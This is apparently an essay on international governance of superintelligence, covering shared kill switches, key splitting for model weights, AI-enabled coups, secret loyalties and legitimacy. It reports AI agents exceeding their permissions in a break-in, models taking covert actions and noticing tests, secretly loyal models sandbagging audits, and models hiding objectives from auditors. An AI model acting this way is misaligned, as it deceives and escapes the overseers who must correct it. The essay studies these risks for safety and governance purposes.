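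Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. Special training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. This is encouraging, but the models also became more likely to notice that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. If the LessWrong objection about patient systems is right, we should expect this kind of ambiguity.

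The most serious evidence from 2026 involves agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exceeded their permissions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, presents the attack as a real-world case of humans losing control of AI.

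Breaking into a company's systems does not require cruelty or a wish for revenge, so the attack is compatible with Davidson's picture of AIs. But however decent the agents might have been in conversation, they still went beyond what they were permitted to do, as his warning about automated tasks suggests. A superintelligence would probably have had far more training on such tasks than current chatbots, and it would face its most important choices while acting, not while chatting. So the premise that AIs are decent is reasonably well supported for conversation but much less so for the situations that matter most here.

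Developers may still be able to improve how such a system behaves. MacAskill and Davidson say alignment researchers have told them that training a model to have a good character has helped it behave well in situations the training did not cover. They also suggest aiming for several independent safeguards, such as honesty, deference to humans and a lack of interest in the distant future, so that the failure of one need not be catastrophic. An AI with the wrong goals might also cooperate if it were very averse to risk, because it could lose everything in a failed takeover.

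## Whether shared control would last

A committee's votes bind a member government only if that government cannot run the superintelligence by itself. If American soldiers can walk into a data centre and make the system obey the president, the president can ignore the committee's vote. To enforce its decisions, the committee therefore has to control the chips and the model weights too.

### Data centres, kill switches and divided weights

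MacAskill's Forethought proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" would place half of the project's computing power in the United States and spread the rest across the other founders' territory. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill says these measures guard against defection by the United States, which might seize the data centres once AGI exists. He still puts half of the computers there because it makes the plan more attractive to Washington, and because electricity there is cheaper and easier to expand.

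The draft treaty includes only the rule about location. It does not mention kill switches or divided weights, although it defines "secure" AGI as models that no state can steal or realistically turn into unsafe ones.

MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the kill switches. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its share if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This is easier to accept but much weaker, because if the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the United States would still have about 78% of the original chips after every other founder had destroyed its share.

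If the switch works by sending the chips a signal to stop, the host can cut the cables first. Chips that run only while they keep receiving fresh permission stop when the cables are cut. But a founder whose permission was essential could shut down the whole project over a trade dispute. Requiring permission from any six of the nine founders would prevent this, while still letting four founders acting together stop the system.

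### How nine founders could share one key

MacAskill suggests dividing the weights with Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. Weights are very large files, so the project would probably encrypt them with a short key and divide the key instead.

Suppose, for example, that the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The project draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and see that it meets the vertical axis at 7. One person alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can meet the axis anywhere.

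For six founders out of nine, the project needs a curve that six points determine:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key, the other five coefficients are random, and the founders receive *f*(1) to *f*(9). Any six founders can work out the curve and therefore *k*. Five founders can fit a curve to their points for every possible key, so pooling their shares tells them nothing. (Real systems use whole numbers and remainders to make this exactly true.)

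Any six of the nine founders could combine their shares to unlock the weights, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the United States. The United States would therefore have no veto over unlocking the weights, though it has one over every major decision. Four founders could prevent unlocking by refusing to take part, and if four lost their shares, nobody could recover the key.

Dividing the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. Chips need the unencrypted weights to run the system at a useful speed, so once six founders have unlocked a copy for a data centre in Virginia, the divided key no longer protects that copy. Training is even harder to secure, because the weights exist in usable form at the training site before anyone can encrypt the finished model. MacAskill does not explain how the project would protect weights in use.

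Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor. This would help against a dishonest technician, but a state could take its time dismantling the machines or order an American chip designer to help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* reports that RAND, a research organisation, found that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government assistance, but here the likely thief is the government that guards the building.

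The project could also split the model itself, so that American data centres held some of its layers and Dutch ones held the rest. No site would have a complete copy. But signals take roughly 70 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, and the system would have to wait for them at every step of a calculation. A state that seized its share of the layers might also be able to retrain the missing ones for much less than the cost of a new model.

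### What happens when the host defects

Suppose the system is running on both sides of the Atlantic and the US president sends troops into the American data centres. The president gains a working copy, half of the chips and probably many of the engineers, since the companies MacAskill names as possible contractors are American or American-owned. If the other founders notice at once and their kill switches work, the troops may find only disabled machines. But someone may have copied the weights the week before, leaving no missing file to alert the other founders.

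The other founders would still have half of the chips and their own copy of the model. They could stop selling chip-making equipment to the United States, forbid their citizens to work on its project and close their markets to its AI products. At the extreme, they could launch cyberattacks or bomb the data centres. MacAskill lists these as threats that might persuade the United States to join, and they could also discourage it from defecting.

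However, most of them work slowly. The seized chips would keep running, so an embargo would hurt the United States only when it needed new ones. By then an intelligence explosion might be well advanced.

Once the system can design and run its own factories, the host may no longer need Dutch machines or Japanese materials. The host could also build weapons to protect the data centres. Foreign markets would matter little to a country whose machines make everything it wants. So the other founders lose leverage as the system improves, while the reward for defecting grows. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

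The system itself might enforce the terms of shared control. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to uphold it. Such a system would refuse the president's orders, so the president would have to retrain the seized copy while the copies abroad kept working for the committee. Whether this would be enough depends on how long retraining takes and how quickly the other founders are willing to act.

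### One shared system or several

Each government could instead have its own superintelligence, so that nobody depended on the host. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that this would end badly if the systems can improve themselves. A leader could order one to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and develop new weapons until it was ready to attack. A first strike would probably win, which favours the ruthless, as in Herd's argument against giving many people such systems. The paper says a handful of governments could survive this, as nine nuclear powers have so far, "but not indefinitely".

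A commenter saw a contradiction in this, because if a first strike is so decisive, the first government with a superintelligence could use the same abilities to stop anyone else from building one. The author replied that this might be feasible but bloody, so a decent leader might put it off until a worse leader acted. After the discussion, the author thought the first group would probably try it despite the risk.

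Even a low risk of attack accumulates. If each of nine governments independently had a one in 1,000 chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack would be 36% over 50 years and 99% over 500. With three governments, it would be 14% over 50 years. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a standoff that lasts for decades may not last for centuries.

A shared system gives fewer governments the means to attack, but whoever captures the only copy faces no rival with an equal system. MacAskill's plan could combine some advantages of shared and separate systems. While the members cooperate, they jointly control one system, and if the United States defects, it faces allies with the same model. This works only if the latest model runs in the allies' data centres. If those data centres do only minor work while the most capable system stays in America,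 the allies cannot deter anyone. However, each additional country that runs the full model could also seize it.

### The Baruch Plan

American planners faced a similar problem with atomic energy in 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to draft a policy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous plants and stockpiles and spread them among countries to maintain a strategic balance. A country could still seize the plants on its territory, but this would clearly signal that it wanted war, and the others would be able to respond.

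MacAskill's proposal to distribute data centres follows the same logic, but that logic worked better for uranium. A country that seized a plant would still have needed time to produce material and build bombs, whereas one that seized a running model could use it the same day.

The plan relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Before presenting it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative, added punishments that no great power could veto. His version would also have required the Soviet Union to accept intrusive inspections in return for what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls a "pinky promise" that the United States would eventually give up its bombs.

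The Soviet Union made a rival proposal within days. Negotiations had effectively failed by the end of the year, though they continued until the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, with much weaker powers.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan's failure had more than enough causes. The two sides had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the American government had lost hope in international control by mid-1946, about when Baruch gave his speech. So we cannot assume that better terms would have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that this is only one case.

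The order of concessions in 1946 is still a useful warning, because MacAskill's treaty would put China in much the same position as the Soviet Union was in then. China would give up its own protection first and rely on a rival to keep its word later. It would have to stop training very large models unless it had permission, in return for some equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. That promise would come from an organisation in which the United States has most of the votes. America's allies have less to give up, since most of them have no leading AI project.

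Two other differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons were. Outsiders can detect bomb tests and missile deployments more easily than AI development. Improving a nuclear arsenal also adds little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Cheating on an AI treaty would therefore be easier to hide and probably more rewarding.

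### How Intelsat changed, and why it ended

Intelsat is a more hopeful case, because its dominant member gave up power on schedule. In 1964 Europe could not build a rival satellite system, but everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted interim terms that favoured the United States in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The Americans cared most about early decisions, such as the type of satellite, and were willing to have less influence later.

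Negotiations on the definitive agreement began in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and the members agreed on a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The United States lost its majority, and COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had until 1979 to hand over management.

Intelsat then became less necessary. Domestic satellite systems competed with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices there, and its rules against price discrimination meant that poor countries paid the lower prices too. With the Cold War over, the United States had much less reason to support this arrangement. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, 37 years after its founding.

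No member needed to seize the satellites, because unhappy members could get the service elsewhere. Armed forces also had their own satellite systems, so no country had entrusted its defence to Intelsat. A founding member of Intelsat for AGI might have no alternative if it left. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. In that case, the bargain that worked for Europe in 1964 would be a bad one for America's allies now, because they would be in a weaker position when they came to renegotiate.

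### When the interim agreement runs out

MacAskill's treaty requires a definitive agreement at most five years after AGI but does not specify what happens if the members miss that deadline. If the interim terms continue, the United States keeps its 52% and has little reason to sign anything less favourable. If they lapse, the committee loses its authority while half of the computers remain on American soil, so deadlock favours the United States in either case.

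The treaty could instead require the project to stop running its most capable models until the members agree. That would pressure every member to reach a deal, but it would be dangerous if a rival outside the project were close behind. It would also work only if the founders could still switch the system off. Intelsat's renegotiation took four years, so the members should probably begin negotiating well before AGI arrives.

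They would also need to decide whether voting shares should change with population. Only 5% of the equity in MacAskill's plan depends on population. A country whose share of the eligible population doubled from 5% to 10% would gain a quarter of a percentage point of equity, and possibly no votes. This hardly matters for a few years, but if the interim shares became permanent, nine countries could still be governing the world after their people had become a tiny part of its population.

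If votes were allocated by population and digital people could vote, a member could gain power by creating digital citizens. New Zealand, which has about five million people, could outvote the United States by creating 500 million of them. Every member would have a reason to produce voters as fast as its computers allowed. Fixed voting shares avoid this, so a definitive treaty might keep them for a time and limit how quickly they could change.

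### How permanent each outcome could be

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They make no claim about how likely this is.

Regimes have fallen because of foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that changed people's values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI soldiers and officials that shared its goals would not rebel. It could also store those goals as a complete AI mind that could judge cases nobody had foreseen. If it kept copies of that mind in different places, the chance that random damage would corrupt most of them would fall exponentially as the number of copies grew.

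AI systems might still drift away from their original values as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system for each important decision, give them different summaries of the case, and let them discuss it. If some line of thought kept changing the copies' values, the institution could forbid it. A very cautious institution could stop philosophy or technological progress altogether.

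The institution would also have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. It could assign an AI guard to watch each of the world's eight billion people. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so the guards would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, they would cost $7 trillion a year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to control extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel.

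*AGI and Lock-in* expresses confidence about preserving information and defending a dominant institution, but less confidence that anyone can rule out every source of drift. Holden Karnofsky's earlier Cold Takes post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap, though it still has to reason about machines that do not exist.

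A committee could use the same methods to make its settlement permanent. But its members have elections and competing interests, so it seems more likely than a single controller or a misaligned system to change course or break up. If it broke up, a single controller or several rival systems could replace it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. If a committee had a 1% chance each year of losing power to a ruler nobody could remove, the chance of this within a century would be 63%. The members might therefore want to make a few rules permanent, such as a ban on permanent rule, and leave the rest open to voting and moral reflection.

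A single controller might never die or be overthrown, because advanced medicine could end ageing and a loyal superintelligence could protect its ruler from coups and assassins. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which suggests that ending ageing alone would lengthen the average dictator's rule by only about four years. The ruler could still have a change of heart, as Herd hopes, but a ruler who feared this could prevent it by letting a digital copy of their present self veto all their later decisions.

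A misaligned system would not age either, and it could copy itself and keep power to itself. *AGI and Lock-in* leaves open whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, but the advantages of copying and error correction do not depend on humans being in charge. The system might still find it hard to keep its goals fixed as it learned and built successors. Its values could then improve or get worse without people having any say.

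## How a few people could capture a committee

A committee can lose control of a superintelligence without anyone seizing a data centre by force. The delegates of an Intelsat for AGI might go on meeting and voting while the system obeyed one president, one chief executive or a handful of engineers. That person or group would then be the single controller, and the other members might find out only when they tried to stop something the system was doing.

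The most detailed study of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. They identify three risk factors: AI workers loyal to the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. All three require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The report is about national governments, but each factor also applies to an international committee.

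### AI workers loyal to one leader

According to Forethought, people's reluctance to obey unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. A leader whose AI had replaced soldiers, officials and engineers would no longer face that check.

The leader of the committee's dominant country has the best opportunity to capture it. Under MacAskill's plan the United States would run the project from day to day, so a president could press for the project's AI workers to obey an American director. The request would sound reasonable, because somebody has to give orders between the committee's occasional meetings. Forethought describes a similar case in which military robots must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. Instructions to obey both the committee and the director would leave the same gap. The director could exploit it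 only if the AI's constitution lacked a clause ranking the committee's orders above everyone else's.

A duty to obey the law might not be enough. In another of the report's examples, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical rules would reduce productivity. If no law forbids it, those engineers would obey an order to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the managers. A treaty would have to explicitly prohibit such secret loyalty.

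A leader could also capture a seat on the committee by taking over his own country. Davidson told Daniel Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, but elected leaders in Venezuela and Hungary had removed checks on their power step by step. AI would help such a leader because he would no longer need a broad coalition of supporters with scruples. His delegate would keep the country's vote but would represent only him. The nine kinds of major decision in MacAskill's draft treaty do not include suspending a member that has stopped being a democracy.

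### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. It reports that a widely used model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This could have happened without anyone planning it, but it shows that a model can favour one person's opinions without telling its users.

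The contracted company would be best placed to deliberately build a secret loyalty into its AI. Forethought thinks executives of AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially once AI systems have replaced their engineers, because then no other human would have to know about it. Each generation of systems could pass the loyalty to the next, until the systems in the armed forces had it too. Even if a military tested its AI carefully before buying it, that might be too late, because the loyalty could have started in an earlier generation.

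The project's own technical leaders could also capture a committee, without winning any votes. In a fictional example from the report, the US government merges all advanced AI development into one project under a director called Nathan Reeves. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has those systems make every later system loyal to him. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

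This works only if the audits fail, which a single international project would make more likely. If the project is far ahead, nobody outside it has the expertise to check its systems, and the AI systems that audit it internally might be loyal to the same people. Several projects of similar strength could supply systems to monitor one another, a check that no voting rule can replace.

Someone trying to capture the committee would not need to control every AI system. Davidson told Filan that 10% might be enough if the other 90% respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. Similarly, a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup because the rest of the army stayed in barracks. Instructing the systems to stay out of disputes between members could therefore help whoever acts first.

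### Exclusive access

Some capabilities, such as designing weapons and breaking into computer networks, are too dangerous to give everybody. A project would therefore restrict access to them, but Forethought points out that executives and heads of state could demand an exemption, citing productivity or national security. They could also hide how capable the system was by having a secretly loyal model deliberately underperform in tests.

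Suppose the American delegation uses the newest model while the other delegations receive a restricted version six months later. If progress were ten times as fast as today, that delay would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The American leader could ask the newer model to find loopholes in the treaty, estimate what each government would accept, and prepare a series of deals that each leave the others slightly worse off. A rule giving all delegations the same model at the same time would prevent this, as long as several members could also see who was using it and for what. But the American majority may decide on its own who gets access inside the project.

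The three factors also reinforce each other. Openly loyal AI workers can build secret loyalties into their successors, and whoever has the best AI system can hide those loyalties from auditors who have weaker systems.

### Advice that delegates cannot check

Few delegates could judge for themselves whether a superintelligence's successor was safe to deploy, so they would probably ask an AI adviser. Whoever controlled that adviser could influence every vote without changing the voting rule. Forethought notes that secretly loyal systems could mislead their principal's opponents on both technical and strategic questions. An adviser might be able to do this without saying anything false, by describing the risks of delay at length and the risks of deployment briefly, or by presenting three options and leaving out a fourth.

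An adviser could also mislead delegates about each other. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, told Filan that military coups exploit soldiers' uncertainty about what other soldiers will do. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. One tactic is to call the senior officers together, announce that they have all agreed, and count on nobody objecting. Forethought imagines a version in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support.

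Something similar could happen in a committee. If one adviser told each of the eight other delegates that the remaining seven had accepted America's terms, all eight might accept terms that none of them wanted. Delegates could fairly easily expose this trick by meeting without the system and asking each other, but technical advice is much harder to check. Advisers from an independent developer would help only if such a developer still existed and its systems were nearly as good.

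### How much protection nine votes provide

Voting rules protect a committee very well against bad leaders who come to power independently. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 5% chance of having a leader bent on domination, and that such leaders would vote for each other's proposals. If the United States can pass a decision alone, a proposal to seize power has a 5% chance of passing. If the decision needs the United States and at least five of the other eight founders, the chance is

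0.05 × Σ C(8, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁸⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 5 to 8.

Here C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* founders out of eight. The sum is about 0.0000154, so the result is about 0.00000077, or one in 1.3 million. By this calculation, the stricter rule is about 65,000 times safer, and protection against capture depends heavily on writing the founders' count into the treaty.

But the nine governments would not be independent. They might all rely on one contractor or one adviser AI, and a political movement could bring similar leaders to power in several countries at once. The table shows what would happen under invented assumptions.

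| Assumption | US can pass it alone | US and five other founders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent leaders | 5% | Less than one in a million |
| A political wave links the nine countries | 5% | 0.24% |
| 1% chance that the contractor controls all nine votes | 6% | 1% |
| A domineering US leader controls the adviser AI, which persuades each other founder half the time | 5% | 1.8% |

A political wave has a 10% chance of occurring and would raise the risk in every country to 32%. Without a wave, the risk is 2%, so each country's average risk is still 5%. The possibility of a wave alone makes the committee about 3,000 times more likely to fail than if the leaders were independent. If the adviser AI persuaded each founder 90% of the time instead of half the time, the committee's risk would rise to almost 5%, and the additional votes would provide practically no protection.

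The contractor's row suggests that adding governments is a poor way to make the committee safer. Twenty governments that depend on one company would still face the 1% risk from that company. If the committee hired two companies, each with an independent 1% risk, and capturing the committee required both, that risk would fall to 0.01%.

The model also covers only proposals that need approval. A president who had already made the system loyal to himself would need the committee to do nothing, and he could use the American veto to ensure that. Under the stricter rule, there is still a 5% chance that a domineering American leader can stop the others from correcting the system.

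### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, describes a committee that faces some of these dangers. Unlike MacAskill's, this committee is American and includes company executives. It holds power in the more hopeful of the two endings, which the scenario presents as a forecast, not a plan.

In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals evidence that the newest AI at OpenBrain, the leading company, is misaligned. In response, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives, which votes 6–4 to slow down. Two members could have reversed that decision by changing sides. The President then shuts down the AGI projects of five rival companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders get places in the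 new structure, and the committee grows to between ten and twenty people, including the President.

Some committee members think about making the AI secretly loyal to themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that an executive might justify this by telling himself that the President will claim the AI if nobody acts first, while the President might reflect that nobody voted for the executive. Rival governments could find such excuses even more easily. In the scenario nobody goes through with it, partly because the plotters fear betrayal by their allies. The AI also reasons in readable English at this stage, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide.

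The committee then adopts several rules. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's written principles, and the system must refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change its successors' goals. The committee's orders outrank those of any individual leader. All members, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of every conversation with the system, so no member can secretly ask it for help against another. The only exception is the logs of ordinary consumers, who have only weaker models.

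Open logs are a good safeguard against exclusive access, though governments would find them harder to accept than executives would, because the logs might contain military secrets. In the scenario, members support different candidates in the 2028 presidential election, and the logs prevent any of them from getting campaign advice secretly. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might otherwise tell the public.

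The logs give much less protection against bad advice. By April 2028 the AI systems are writing most of the safety case for their own successor, and human researchers can no longer keep up. Committee members can read everything the system tells their colleagues, but they can't judge whether it is true. The members also tell voters little about themselves. When people ask who controls the AI, the Vice President refers vaguely to a group of experts and argues that Congress would be too slow.

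AI 2027's summary calls this outcome a "committee takeover", but the full text leaves open what the committee finally does. Members who want to share power could alert Congress, which might regain control if the committee were too divided to use the AI against Congress. Or a ruthless faction could purge its opponents, overrule them or buy them off with a slightly larger share of power. The committee would still exist, but the number of members with real power could fall from twenty to three. Kokotajlo and Lifland also think the committee would subvert democracy if it permanently denied the public access to honest superintelligent systems.

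This story illustrates that open logs and joint approval work only while the members distrust each other enough to use them, though a story cannot show how a real committee would behave. A committee of governments has an advantage over a committee of one government's officials, because a president can dismiss his own officials but not another country's delegate.

### Safeguards against capture

Several of Forethought's proposals would suit a project with nine founders. Different human teams could control different stages of development, and the founders could place them in different countries, so that no single team could insert a loyalty into the model unnoticed. The project could also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. If every founder kept a copy of the fingerprint, its inspectors could check that the running model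 was the one the committee had approved. The fingerprint would not show whether the model was already disloyal when it was fingerprinted.

The report also recommends that AI systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup, and that projects share information with legislators from all major parties. Sharing information this way would be especially useful if a leader had captured their country's delegation, because opposition legislators there would still receive it. For military systems, the report suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of weapons, and installing off-switches that work without the AI's cooperation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* adds that a project should plan its response to internal power grabs in advance, and that its board should set firm limits on the authority of AI systems that do research.

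Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but still expects them to help because some would-be usurpers would act only if they saw an easy chance. As with deals to share power, governments and companies have most reason to agree on safeguards before anyone knows who will win. This argument is stronger for a treaty that no member can amend alone.

The most effective safeguard might be to avoid a single project. Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks, though it accepts that one project could reduce racing and better protect model weights. Kokotajlo's team has since moved in the same direction. Rodriguez and Cox describe its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and spend a decade on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely.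 According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan involves "multiple companies across multiple countries" rather than one joint project. The companies could audit each other as rivals, but the plan would work only if governments could verify that none of them was racing ahead.

### What auditors have been able to find

Research suggests that auditors have some chance of detecting a model's hidden loyalties if they have deep access to it, and very little otherwise. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to conceal an objective and tested whether auditors could discover it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that auditors with enough access could, although the model hid its objective well in normal use. Asking the model about its objective did not work.

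Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested models that favoured one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. Auditors who could only prompt the models did not find the loyalty unless they knew whom it served. Even then, the most successful of five standard methods exposed it in at most 17% of attempts.

A committee's auditors would at least have a short list of suspects, including the nine leaders, the contractor's executives and the project's senior staff. But they would have to guess what triggers the loyalty. Testing 30 suspects with 1,000 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 600,000 conversations and miss any trigger not on their list. They would also need to compare the results with those from other models, because Lamerton and Roger found that models not trained to be loyal sometimes gave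 answers that looked loyal.

Inspecting the training data worked better. When one example in eight was malicious, five of the seven examples that an AI monitor rated most worrying were malicious. When only about one in 32 was malicious, one of the three rated most worrying was. Finding even one malicious example could start an investigation, though these samples are tiny and a skilled attacker might use data that looks harmless. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, which they think may be more effective. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists two open problems: detecting loyalties with such methods and removing them once found.

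The founders would therefore need the right to inspect the contractor's training data, code and models from the beginning. They should demand it before they award the contract, while they can still choose another company.

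## Which arrangement would be legitimate

Even if nobody captured the committee, it would decide the future of more than seven billion people outside its nine member countries. It might have the power to rule them without the right to do so. A government that has this right is legitimate, and philosophers have proposed three sources for the right.

One source of legitimacy is consent, where people accept a government's authority, usually by electing representatives they can later replace. Another is fair procedure, where decisions come from a process that treats everyone as an equal, whatever it decides. The third is good results, such as peace, health and wealth.

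The committee could claim the first two within its member countries. Voters in nine democracies would elect the governments that sign the treaty, though American voters would have far more say than Dutch ones because the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Nigerians and Brazilians would have no delegate and could not vote out any of the member governments.

A chief executive who controlled a superintelligence would have at most the consent of shareholders, who appointed him to run a company. An elected president could claim broader consent, but only from the voters of one country and for a fixed term. If either of them ignored a lawful dismissal, they could no longer justify their control by how they were chosen, and could appeal only to results. A misaligned system could appeal only to results from the start, since nobody intended it to pursue the goals it has.

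### Whether a kind ruler could claim more than good results

People might vote to hand power to a ruler they trusted, or to a value-aligned AI. A fair referendum would provide both consent and a fair procedure, but only while people could change their minds. Otherwise, their descendants would live under a choice they never made. A superintelligence might also be so persuasive that winning the vote would prove little. So a benevolent ruler can claim consent and a fair procedure, as well as good results, only while people can still dismiss him, but then he is no longer a single controller who answers to nobody.

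Knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that it does. A doctor may know better than her patients what they should eat, but that does not entitle her to force them to eat it.

Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the most promising defence of government by AI, but doubts that people could still judge the record of a superintelligence. It would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to assess it.

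Even an arrangement with excellent results could face an objection from republican political theory (unrelated to the American party), which defines freedom as non-domination. In Philip Pettit's version, you are dominated if someone is able to interfere in your life as they please, whether or not they ever do. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master, who may never be beaten but still has to keep his master in a good mood. By this standard, Herd's generous ruler wrongs everyone from the first day, even if he makes them all very rich, because he could take it all back.

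Non-domination can't be the only thing that matters, since someone in danger of starving might reasonably prefer a kind master to a violent free-for-all. But it explains why a comfortable life under a ruler no one can remove could still be bad. People would have reason to flatter him and keep quiet about his mistakes.

This objection also applies to the committee. Its members could restrain each other but would have no duty to do so for outsiders, who would be as much at the mercy of nine governments as of one. MacAskill and Hadshar want to give non-members large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. These would reduce domination only if non-members could enforce them, for instance through a court whose rulings the superintelligence had to follow or by holding some of the kill switches.

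### Six tests for an AI that governs

Rost applies six tests to a superintelligence with a limited job in government, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. The system is aligned at least in the sense that it tries to do its job. People can legally suspend it, and they must renew its mandate from time to time. Rost still finds that it fails four of the tests because of the gap in ability between it and people, which would remain however engineers built the system.

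| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Can citizens contest and control what it does? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
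| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Accountability | Can somebody demand explanations and impose penalties? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or switch it off? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |

The verdict on legitimacy depends on why people cannot follow the system's reasons. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developer withheld its workings as a trade secret, so disclosure would have solved the problem. People might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasons even after full disclosure. Rost accepts that this failure would no longer be structural if people turned out only to lack good tools for reading the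 system.

Rost also argues that a superintelligence limited to reasoning people can follow would lose the advantage that justified using it. This is probably too strong. Checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding it, so a superintelligence could justify some decisions with arguments that people could check but would never have discovered. This would be harder for forecasts and for decisions that require weighing many considerations at once.

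Subsidiarity could fail without anyone breaking a rule. Parliaments that saw the system doing well might hand it one more task each year, and each handover would be democratic. A pandemic or a financial crash could speed this up. After a few decades, elected governments might have little left to decide.

The checks would also tend to fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and replace him. Every check on a superintelligence depends on the same overseers being able to judge the system's work. If three independent checks each missed a bad decision 20% of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time, but that figure would rise to 20% if they all relied on one judgement.

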